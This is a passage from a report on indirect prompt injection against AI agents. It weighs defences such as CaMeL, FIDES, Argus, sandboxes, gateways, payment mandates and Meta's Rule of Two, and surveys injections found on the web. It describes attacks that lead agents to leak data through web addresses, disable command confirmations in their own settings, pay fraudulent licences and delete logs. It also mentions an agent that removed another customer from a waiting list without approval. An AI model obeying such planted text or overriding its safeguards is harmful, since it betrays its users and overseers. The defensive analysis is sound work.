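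The first restricts which websites the agent can use during a task. Chrome's design keeps one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. An agent buying the ingredients for a recipe might read a cookery site and fill a basket at a supermarket, with no access to the user's bank. Chrome can also withhold an advertisement from the model if it comes from a site on neither list. Before the agent can add a site, a separate check that never sees the content of web pages has to decide that the site is relevant to the task.

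The second protection is another model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so a planted instruction can't reach it directly. Anthropic's auto mode withholds tool results from its judge for the same reason.

Parker says that CaMeL and the two-model pattern partly inspired this design, but this design's guarantee is much weaker than CaMeL's. Chrome's main model still reads untrusted pages and plans its next step from them. The critic is a language model, so it can approve a harmful action by mistake. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) tells business customers that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" if someone tries to hijack the agent, but no model's judgement is reliable enough to guarantee this.

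Ordinary code enforces the list of sites, which gives real protection against an attack that starts on one website and tries to reach another. Another fixed check stops the agent from opening a web address it has made up, unless the address is already publicly known, because a made-up address could carry stolen data. However, a variant of the critic decides whether a new site is relevant, so the list also depends on a model's judgement. Separating sites also doesn't stop an attack that stays within one site. If a hidden instruction in a Gmail message tells the agent to forward other Gmail messages, the agent never has to leave Gmail, so the critic, the filter or the user has to stop the attack.

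### Policies that people get wrong

A computer enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that someone has to write its policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked around application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

Defaults can also be wrong. In the version of FIDES that Microsoft offers to developers, an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. If a developer connects a new email tool and forgets the label, the agent will treat strangers' emails as trusted. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges this and asks developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would interrupt more legitimate work until developers had labelled their tools.

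Broad labels can also hide a threat. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to what it returns, and it marks everything in a private code repository as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private bug report, the server will label the email as trusted even though an outsider wrote it.

Some sensible rules don't fit CaMeL's policies because each policy checks one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before its agent finishes, a rule that no single call breaks. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the agent runs it and, if the plan breaks a rule, sends it back to the planning model for repair. This can catch a missing step, but only if someone has thought of the rule.

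### Shipped products and research code

Chrome's protections are part of a shipped product. Google started with a simpler version that kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. By August 2026 Berschadski was describing the critic and the site limits as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature, but did not say whether Google had added the separate list of sites the agent may only read.

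FIDES is available but experimental. In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) still listed new design patterns as research. In May 2026 it announced FIDES as an optional part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft demonstrates it with an agent that handles public bug reports, one of which contains a hidden request to publish a file of passwords and keys. The agent can read the file, but the framework then marks the agent's context as private. Because the tool for posting comments accepts only public data, the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has a similar experimental feature, which users must switch on and which so far covers only some of the tools from GitHub's own server.

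CaMeL and ROPE are research code, as are the extensions that let CaMeL agents work together and check plans in advance. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* that adding CaMeL to an existing agent would require developers to rebuild the software that connects the model to its tools. They are promoting a rival defence that needs no such rebuilding, but the experience of Peters-Gill and colleagues supports them. Peters-Gill's team first had to document the exact format of what every tool returns, because CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's results before it has seen any.

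## The case for limiting what a hijacked agent can do

CaMeL and FIDES work inside the agent, so developers have to build the agent around them. A company can also restrict an agent from outside, with the kinds of controls it already uses for staff and servers, such as accounts, permissions, locked-down machines, spending limits and logs. Security agencies and the companies that sell those controls favour this approach. Both assume that attackers will hijack some agents, and try to keep the damage from each hijacking small, detectable and reversible.

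Some simple arithmetic shows the appeal. If attackers make n attempts, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each success costs the victim L, the expected loss is

n × p × L

Cutting L, the loss from a successful attack, from £5,000 to £50 (invented figures) reduces the expected loss as much as making the agent a hundred times harder to fool. But p, the chance that an attack succeeds, depends on the attacker, and a new technique can raise it suddenly. A bank can enforce a £50 limit whoever is attacking, and a limit of £50 a day caps the daily loss even if every attempt succeeds. Private data is harder to protect this way, because a single leaked file may do all the damage.

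### What security agencies advise

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants developers to rely mainly on safeguards that don't involve a language model. He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company can't search its files, so an agent reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either, but most email assistants on sale break this rule.

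He also uses the comparison with SQL injection to warn about timing. Websites adopted databases before most developers had dealt with the flaw, and safer defaults came only after about a decade of breaches. He fears that companies are repeating this with language models, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced it on 30 April. The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

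One of their hypothetical scenarios shows how several ordinary mistakes combine. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, gains all of the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The company is slow to notice because the logs show a trusted agent doing what looks like its usual work. There are products meant to address almost every weakness in this scenario.

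### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

An agent that borrows its user's login looks exactly like the user to every service it visits. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys and tied to an approved role. The organisation would keep a register of these identities and refuse access to any agent that isn't on it.

They also want to replace permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when a job is finished, and to have systems check permissions at every request. In another of their scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on an approval it received at start-up, even after an attacker has taken over one of its tools.

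Microsoft sells this kind of control as Entra Agent ID, which lists agents in the same company directory as staff. Administrators can set rules for an agent's access, make a named person responsible for it and switch it off. Okta, a rival in identity management, offers Cross App Access, which lets administrators decide which applications an agent may connect to, instead of leaving each employee to approve the connections. In AgentForger, the forged agent inherited access that an employee had already granted, so a central list of agents and their connections would have given administrators somewhere to look for it.

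Short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft, because a stolen credential that expires in ten minutes is much less useful than one that lasts a year. But an attacker who has hijacked the agent doesn't need to steal a credential, because the agent can request a new one whenever the old one expires. The credential therefore also has to be narrow, for example by letting the agent read only one customer's record while it handles that customer's complaint.

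### Sandboxes for code and browsing

A sandbox limits the damage from a command the agent should never have run. A sandboxed coding agent might be able to change files in one project but have no access to the programmer's passwords or to unapproved websites. The restriction on websites matters as much as the one on files, because an agent with an open internet connection can still leak everything in the sandbox.

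Anthropic has released Claude Code's sandbox as open-source software. It uses operating-system features to confine commands to chosen folders, and routes their internet traffic through a program that allows only approved sites. The security company Sophos describes another tool, nono, which sets an agent's permissions at startup so that the model can't override them, and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. Nono is for programmers working on their own machines and doesn't suit agents that run remotely for long periods.

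OpenClaw can run its tools in a separate container for each session, but users have to switch this on. Its documentation describes the container as "not a perfect security boundary". Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let an attacker escape the container. A virtual machine, which runs its own operating system, gives stronger separation but uses more memory and takes longer to start.

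Sandboxes also fail if the agent can change them. Kashyap and colleagues cite a flaw in GitHub Copilot, in which planted instructions led the agent to edit a settings file and turn off the confirmation step for commands, so it could run the attacker's command without asking. The flaws in Cursor's sandbox were similar. An agent should therefore have no power over the software that confines it. In a security guide for businesses, OpenAI sets the same standard for permissions, which must hold even when the agent is mistaken or misaligned.

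For browsing, the simplest sandbox is a browser without the user's logins. OpenAI offers a logged-out mode in Atlas. In this mode, a page that hijacks the agent can't use it to read the user's mail or move money from their bank. The agent can still compare prices or gather public information, but it can't do anything that needs an account.

### Argus

A fixed sandbox requires someone to decide in advance what the agent may access, which is difficult when the agent's tasks vary. Argus, a research system that Kashyap and colleagues built, works out the limits from each request to the agent. It monitors the agent's system calls, the requests that every program must make to the operating system's core (the kernel) to open a file, start another program or use the network. Developers don't need to change the agent to use Argus.

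1. Argus records what the user types, through a channel that web pages and files can't write to.
2. A language model that sees only the user's words lists the files and websites they name, and what the user wants done with each. Ordinary software deletes any item that doesn't appear word for word in the request.
3. The agent can read most files and change those in its working folder. Argus pauses any attempt to send data, change files elsewhere, delete older files or interfere with other programs, unless the request or the company's standing rules allow it.
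4. A second language model judges whether the paused action fits the request. Argus allows the action only if that model approves it with at least 70% confidence.
5. Otherwise Argus stops the command but leaves the agent running, so that it can find another way to do the task. After ten such stops, Argus ends the session.

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing test, and a file in the project contains a planted instruction to upload a cloud password. Argus lets the agent edit the project and download packages. When a program opens the password file, Argus marks that program, and the mark passes to any program that receives its data. The upload then has to go through step 4, even if the destination is normally allowed.

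Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on a benchmark they wrote. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked in any of the runs.

| Model | Scenarios attacked successfully, no defence | With Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
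| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

The attack columns leave out 15 scenarios in which the attacker tried and failed to switch Argus off. Most of the published totals also leave them out, but the published 38.9% for GPT-5.1 with Argus includes them.

Argus did best against conspicuous actions. On GPT-5.1, attacks that ran the attacker's commands succeeded in all 15 scenarios without Argus and in none with it. Attacks that leaked data after a web search still succeeded in 12 of 15, because legitimate research also consists of searches and web requests. In these cases Argus depends on the language model in step 4, so it has the same weakness as a filter. Another 14 of its 49 failures on GPT-5.1 came from scenarios that put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which Argus is designed to trust.

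On the same benchmark and model, Argus stopped 61.1% of attacks and CaMeL stopped 54.8%. The benchmark's agent works entirely through typed commands, which suits Argus better than CaMeL. Argus runs only on Linux, doesn't cover browser agents and can't follow an attack from one agent to another.

### Gateways between agents and their tools

If an agent connects directly to ten MCP servers, someone has to manage ten sets of permissions. A gateway is a single checkpoint between the agent and those servers. It can hide tools that the company hasn't approved, hold the credentials instead of giving them to the agent, reject forbidden calls and record the rest. Docker's open-source MCP Gateway also runs the servers in separate containers.

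The agencies recommend allowing only approved tools, in versions the organisation has checked. They also want tool descriptions to be plain and standard, because agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

A gateway could have caught the changed description in Invariant Labs' first WhatsApp experiment. It could also have blocked messages to numbers outside the user's contacts. That rule is easy to enforce for a personal assistant, but it would be a nuisance for a sales team that regularly writes to new customers.

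### Limits on links and outgoing data

Limits on outgoing data are meant to stop the last step of a theft. OpenAI's Safe Url looks for requests that would send information the agent learnt in the conversation to an outside party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI also checks whether a web address is already publicly known before the agent opens it automatically, much as Chrome does.

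These checks would stop the simplest version of EchoLeak, in which the address of an image carried the data. They are weaker when the agent has a legitimate way to send information. An email to a customer is supposed to contain things the agent has learnt, so software can't block it just for containing them. An agent can also reveal a little by choosing which public page to open.

### Signed payment permissions

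Anyone who has an ordinary card number can try to buy anything with it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations, replaces this broad power with signed records called mandates.

If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the user signs a mandate for exactly those items at that price. If a hijacked agent then changes the basket, the signature no longer matches and the payment should fail. If the user is away, the agent works from a mandate signed earlier, such as permission to buy two concert tickets for under £150 when they go on sale. The bank and card network also receive a separate mandate showing that an agent was involved.

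Visa and Mastercard have similar schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce replace the card number with a token tied to a particular agent, and the token can carry limits on how the agent spends. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests to shops, so shops can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot.

An approved agent may still have been hijacked. The signature shows which agent sent the request, but not whose instruction it was following. A mandate gives more protection because it records what the user agreed to, and a narrow mandate gives the most. An attacker who hijacks the agent with the £150 mandate might still get it to buy bad seats from a dishonest seller, but can't get it to buy a £900 laptop.

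### The Rule of Two and a travel agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick way to decide which access to remove. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

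An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property is wider because it covers deleting a file or making a payment as well as sending data out.

Suppose a user wants an agent to book a hotel for a conference. The agent reads hotel websites and guests' reviews (A), has the user's calendar, passport number and card (B), and can reserve and pay (C). Because it does all three, it breaks the rule, and there are three ways to fix the agent.

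| Property to restrict | What the agent loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | The open web and guests' reviews | Book and pay by itself, using information from trusted suppliers |
| B: private data | The calendar, passport number, card and logged-in accounts | Search freely and suggest hotels for the user to book |
| C: outside actions | The power to reserve or pay without approval | Choose a hotel that fits the user's plans and prepare the booking |

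Meta picks the third repair for its example of a travel assistant. A person confirms every reservation or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has written itself. Without the second control, a planted instruction could make the agent leak the passport number by putting it in a web address and opening that address, and the user would not be asked to confirm anything.

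The first repair is harder than it looks because even a trusted booking site carries descriptions written by thousands of hotels, any of which could contain a planted instruction. The developer would have to limit the agent to details such as prices, dates and locations. The second repair protects the user's data, but a hijacked agent could still send spam or make false enquiries in large numbers.

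Meta also lets an agent change its access partway through a session. The travel agent could first search the web without knowing who the traveller is. The software would then permanently cut off the agent's outside communication before giving it the calendar and passport number to draft the booking. A malicious hotel page might still bias the agent's choice, but couldn't get the passport number out unless the user approved a booking that contained it. Starting a new session also works, as long as nobody pastes in the old session's notes, since they may contain the attacker's text.

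Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically", but this is true only when software removes some of the agent's access, not when the rule relies on a person's approval. Meta effectively concedes this by warning that a user may confirm blindly. It also accepts that human approval suits background agents poorly, and that the rule doesn't cover lesser harms, such as a false hotel recommendation.

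### Noticing an attack and undoing it

David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious behaviour, possibly including everything the model reads and writes as well as its tool calls. He expects attackers to need practice, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. This should work against someone experimenting on a live system, but it won't help much if the attacker practises elsewhere, because the victim's logs will contain only the finished attack. The MemGhost team, for example, practised on a local imitation of a personal agent.

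The logs need protection too. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and has permission to change files across a company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. They also acknowledge that agents produce huge, repetitive logs and can act faster than people can monitor.

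Some actions are easy to make reversible. An agent can save a draft instead of sending it, move a file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it, or reserve a room with free cancellation. Others can be reversed only with somebody else's help. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The agent took this shortcut without an attacker's involvement, but a hijacked agent could do the same. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising individuals, too, to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Nobody can reverse a leak of private data, so controls on data have to prevent it.

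### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies on technology, took the strictest position in December 2025. It told businesses to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. Besides prompt injection, Gartner worried about stolen logins, expensive mistakes such as booking the wrong flights, and employees having the browser complete their security training. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes Gartner's analysts as saying that security chiefs must block all such browsers "in the foreseeable future".

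A ban prevents all the damage if employees obey it. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 replied that blanket bans seldom last, and that companies should assess the AI service behind each browser instead. His point is stronger now that ordinary Chrome includes an agent, because a company can no longer avoid the problem just by refusing to install a new browser.

Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn its advice, which it always described as temporary. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* (2026) was still citing it in March, in an article promoting the company's own browser for agents. Since then, companies have gained more ways to control browsers. *10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026* (Alspach, 2026) describes a major push by security companies, including Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike.

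Gartner has also moved from warning about another agent, OpenClaw, to explaining how to use it. Early in 2026 it called OpenClaw's security risks "unacceptable", as Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) reports. By May it was offering Chinese-speaking customers a webinar on using OpenClaw safely, *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), which mentioned growing demand from employees. That doesn't show that Gartner has changed its mind about browsers, and Zenity's attacks in August suggest that its original worry about them was still justified. Blocking therefore remains a sensible default for any AI browser a company hasn't assessed.

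Government agencies have not gone as far as a ban. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep exploring and adopting AI to improve their cyber security, but warned about the risks of agents.

### Harm within legitimate permissions

The main objection to all these controls is that an attacker may not need to break any of them. A purchasing agent has to be able to pay suppliers, and a hijacked one can pay the wrong supplier. Kashyap and colleagues exclude such attacks from their security claims for Argus. If the user asks the agent to edit a file, for example, Argus won't stop the agent from writing something false in it.

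An agent's permissions are usually much wider than its task requires. The purchasing agent in the agencies' scenario could change any contract and approve any payment. A company could instead let it pay only existing suppliers, only against a matching order and only up to a set amount. A separate system that the agent can't influence could handle changes to bank details. An attacker might still trigger an early payment to a genuine supplier, but the company would lose far less and have a good chance of getting the money back.

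The agencies also recommend dividing work between agents with different roles, and requiring more than one agent to agree before a moderate-stakes action. For high-stakes actions, they also recommend a person's approval. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all read the same planted text or run on the same model. It works better if the second agent sees different evidence, such as the original order instead of the supplier's email.

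Limiting an agent's access can't prevent all harm when its job is to make the decision an attacker wants to influence. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant hides an instruction to approve the CV for interview. The system needs no extra access to obey, and the log shows it doing what the recruiter installed it to do. One rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The system would then have only the applicant's privileges while reading the CV, and applicants can't invite themselves to interview. A person would have to make the decision, which removes much of the reason for having the system.

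The agencies avoid most of this problem by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice rules out assistants that read a company's email, which Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already sell. An organisation that uses one anyway can set permissions that stop it from forwarding a month of messages, but permissions can't stop a planted email from making it leave something important out of a summary. For that, the organisation still depends on the model to resist the attack, or on someone reading the original.

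## How often agents are attacked online

Researchers can hijack agents on demand, but it is much less clear how often criminals try. The security company Check Point says indirect injection is becoming "a routine attack path rather than a theoretical one". When Google searched the public web for such injections, it found mostly pranks, marketing and attempts to keep AI systems away from websites.

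Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A web page can carry planted text that no agent reads. An agent can read the text and ignore it, or obey it and do nothing worse than write a silly summary. Nearly all the published evidence is about planted text. Much less covers agents that obeyed it, and very little covers people who lost money or data.

### Google's search of the web

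In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches came from articles and research papers explaining prompt injection, so Gemini then judged whether each suspicious passage belonged in its document or looked out of place, and people checked the results.

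Many of the real injections were harmless. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* mentions an instruction for AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Other site owners wanted assistants to add useful context to a summary, recommend their business or go away. One tried to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading.

Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, including instructions to collect login details and email them to the attacker. A few other sites contained instructions for agents to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. It concluded that most of the malicious text came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It saw little use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

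Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 cases or from 2,500 to 3,300. Two measurements three months apart are also weak evidence of a trend.

### A survey with full counts

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) published much more detailed figures in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, which came to 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Their software looked for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers checked these, often in groups of near-identical text, and confirmed 12,075 as instructions meant for an AI system.

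The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages and only 285 hosts. That is about one in every 124,000 pages examined, so an agent that opened 1,000 of the examined pages at random would have less than a 1% chance of encountering an injection. Agents don't browse at random, though, and an attacker can raise that chance by getting a page into the search results for a particular query.

The study's headline total is higher, at 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The other 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched these only for pages containing the phrases, so the extra cases are useful as examples but can't show how common injections are.

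The total also depends heavily on what is counted as one attack. One template, which tells an AI system to send its user to a particular website, appears 1,262 times on 359 pages, all on a single host. A security company could count that as 1,262 attacks or as one site owner's decision.

The table shows the purposes of the injections in the full collection. Injections with more than one purpose appear in more than one row.

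| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, promotion and theft as offensive, which could make up to two-thirds of the injections look like attacks. But the most common template in the collection is just a request for random numbers, and much of the disruption seems to come from site owners trying to make their pages useless to crawlers, the programs that gather text for AI companies.

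The more alarming cases are the 13 attempts at data theft and 157 hostile commands, such as orders to delete files or a database. Together they make up about 1% of the collection, and some are plainly jokes, including one request for a limerick about cheese along with the stolen data. The categories don't include payment fraud, although security companies have found several attempts at it.

Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material such as job adverts and product listings. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other visitor contributions, where a stranger would usually plant an injection on somebody else's page.

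About 70% of the full collection was in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers (technical details that a server sends before the page) and comments in the page's code. This placement doesn't prove bad intent, because a message meant for crawlers doesn't need to be visible to people.

Many of the injections were also old. About two-thirds of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection then. This doesn't show whether the total is growing, because the check left out pages whose owners had removed the injection before October 2025.

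### Whether models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the injections they had found. They took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models obeyed the planted text in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

The highest rate was 8%, for the smallest models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes its code, including the clues that a line was hidden from human readers. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for two formats that kept the page's structure. It was 0.2% for the server's complete response, but about a quarter of those trials produced no usable answer because the material was too long for some models. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

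These rates are a poor guide to the danger facing an agent. The models had no tools, so the trials can't show whether an agent would have sent money or deleted a file. Many of the injections asked for obvious nonsense, which is easier to recognise than a request that fits the user's task. An instruction in a header would also be missing from the plain text, so some models may have been counted as resisting instructions they never received.

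### What the surveys miss

Both surveys searched for familiar phrases, so they were bound to find mostly crude attacks. They would have missed anything worded like the EchoLeak email, which read like an ordinary request to an employee. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task outright. But many of their search phrases were variations on such instructions, so the figure reflects their choice of phrases as much as what is on the web.

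The surveys also didn't cover the places where an attack on an agent could do the most damage. Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and most social media, which Google plans to study separately. It also doesn't contain anybody's email, calendar or private documents. An attacker who wants one company's files can send it a single message, which won't appear in a public archive.

Even on the open web, a site can show an injection only to AI agents and give everyone else a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues say they would have missed such injections, along with instructions in images and many in languages other than English. They describe their count as a lower bound.

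These surveys also don't cover poisoned software. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET has identified a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. A coding agent could install one without encountering the kind of text the surveys looked for.

The low sophistication of planted text on public web pages is therefore weak evidence about email or targeted attacks. But the surveys do give good reason to doubt that a criminal planted the text on the average such page.

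### Cases from security companies

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described thirteen cases in March 2026. The most convincing is a scam advertisement for military glasses, whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The attacker put effort into these attempts, using several languages, hidden text and encoded instructions, and had a clear financial motive. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad-checking system in real use.

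Other pages in the same report contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid service or send $5,000 through PayPal. Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%). Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. A hidden instruction for an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent with a database ever reads it.

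In April, Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Two of the ten payloads were attempts to get money, and others were attempts to get a secret access key or delete files. Several look like jokes or self-promotion. One instructs AI systems to write a poem about corn, and another instructs them to credit the site's author and keep inserting the word "cows". A third is labelled "AI funnies" in the page's code, which Sewani interprets as cover for an attack.

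Sewani concludes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but the report doesn't show any agent taking such an action. Sewani also suggests that similar wording on several sites is a sign of organised tooling, but people copying a well-known joke would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Sewani's report with Google's and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

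Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* has better evidence of organised fraud. In the first of two campaigns, the attacker built a website for a fake programming library and pushed it up the search results. The attacker used hidden text to tell coding agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. The site showed human programmers the same payment options. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account whose ten repositories linked to similar sites.

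The low price helps the scam, because an ordinary spending limit wouldn't stop a $3 payment. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received other payments, but they were larger than the scam requested, so they were probably unrelated to it.

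The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and presented the fake site to AI systems as the official one. When Zscaler also gave the models the real site, none accepted the fake one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. An agent that starts from a list of genuine addresses would be much harder to fool in this way.

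Adding these companies' cases together would count some twice. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the $5,000 PayPal request, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the running-shoe site.

### Check Point's detection counts

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts Check Point observed. That share is roughly a thousand times Khodayari and colleagues' rate for web pages, though the two figures measure very different things.

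Check Point Research treats the rise as a sign of indirect injection because attacks planted in documents, or aimed at agents, tend to be longer. That is a reasonable guess, but a user can also paste in a long jailbreak, and a company testing its own defences can set off the same detector. The summary of the findings uses tentative wording such as "this pattern suggests", but a heading in Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* states as fact that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold.

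Forcepoint, Zscaler, Check Point and Unit 42's parent company all sell protection against these attacks, and all but Check Point use their reports to promote it. The cases they report may still be real, and these companies see traffic that academics can't. But they have a commercial reason to call every site owner an attacker, to judge how serious a threat is by its wording, and to treat a laboratory result as real-world harm. Google has mixed incentives because it sells security products but also wants people to trust its own agents.

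### Tools for sale

Criminals are preparing to use these attacks, even if they haven't yet done so on a large scale. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes tools on closed criminal forums that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) also reported that criminals were developing such tools.

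The calendar tool puts its instruction in what looks like a meeting agenda. The invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and an assistant may read it while summarising the day. Sellers also plan to put instructions in online advertisements, which would let an attacker reach agents through websites whose owners had done nothing wrong.

An advertisement for a tool doesn't prove that the tool works. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would even process the text in one of the PDFs, because of where the seller had put it. It also says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation, not from attacks in the wild. Proofpoint thinks this is because criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. This seems plausible, and suggests that attacks could increase quickly once agents become the easier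 target.

### Confirmed losses

The table separates planted text and criminal tools from signs that an agent obeyed and from actual losses.

| Source | What it found | Agent or model affected | Money or data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Injections in a web archive, number not given | None shown | None shown |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 injections | Models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 summarising trials | None shown |
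| Unit 42 | Thirteen described cases | None shown | None shown |
| Sewani | Ten described cases | None shown | None shown |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns | Four of 26 models paid in a sandbox | None tied to the campaigns |
| Check Point Research | Long malicious prompts, nearly 1% of those observed | None shown | None shown |
| Proofpoint | Tools for sale and samples of their output | None shown | None shown |

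None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost money or data because planted text hijacked an agent. The title of SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* could easily lead readers to conclude that real agents had paid criminals. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), attributes financial losses to the two campaigns Zscaler reported, but Zscaler's own report doesn't support that.

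There is some evidence that real agents have acted on unchecked material. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that agents did so inside corporate networks in August 2026. Researchers had found 120 websites whose llms.txt files, which guide AI tools around a site, contained unclaimed references that criminals could have taken over. The installations seem to have been part of the researchers' own test, so they show that companies were exposed, but not that criminals had exploited them.

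Losses could also happen without anyone recognising the cause. A $3 charge for a software licence looks like a normal purchase, and many of the successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition left no sign in the agent's final message. A company that traced a leak to its agent might choose not to disclose it. The lack of a documented victim in these reports is therefore a reason to doubt that such losses are routine, but it doesn't show that they are rare.

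### Records that would settle the question

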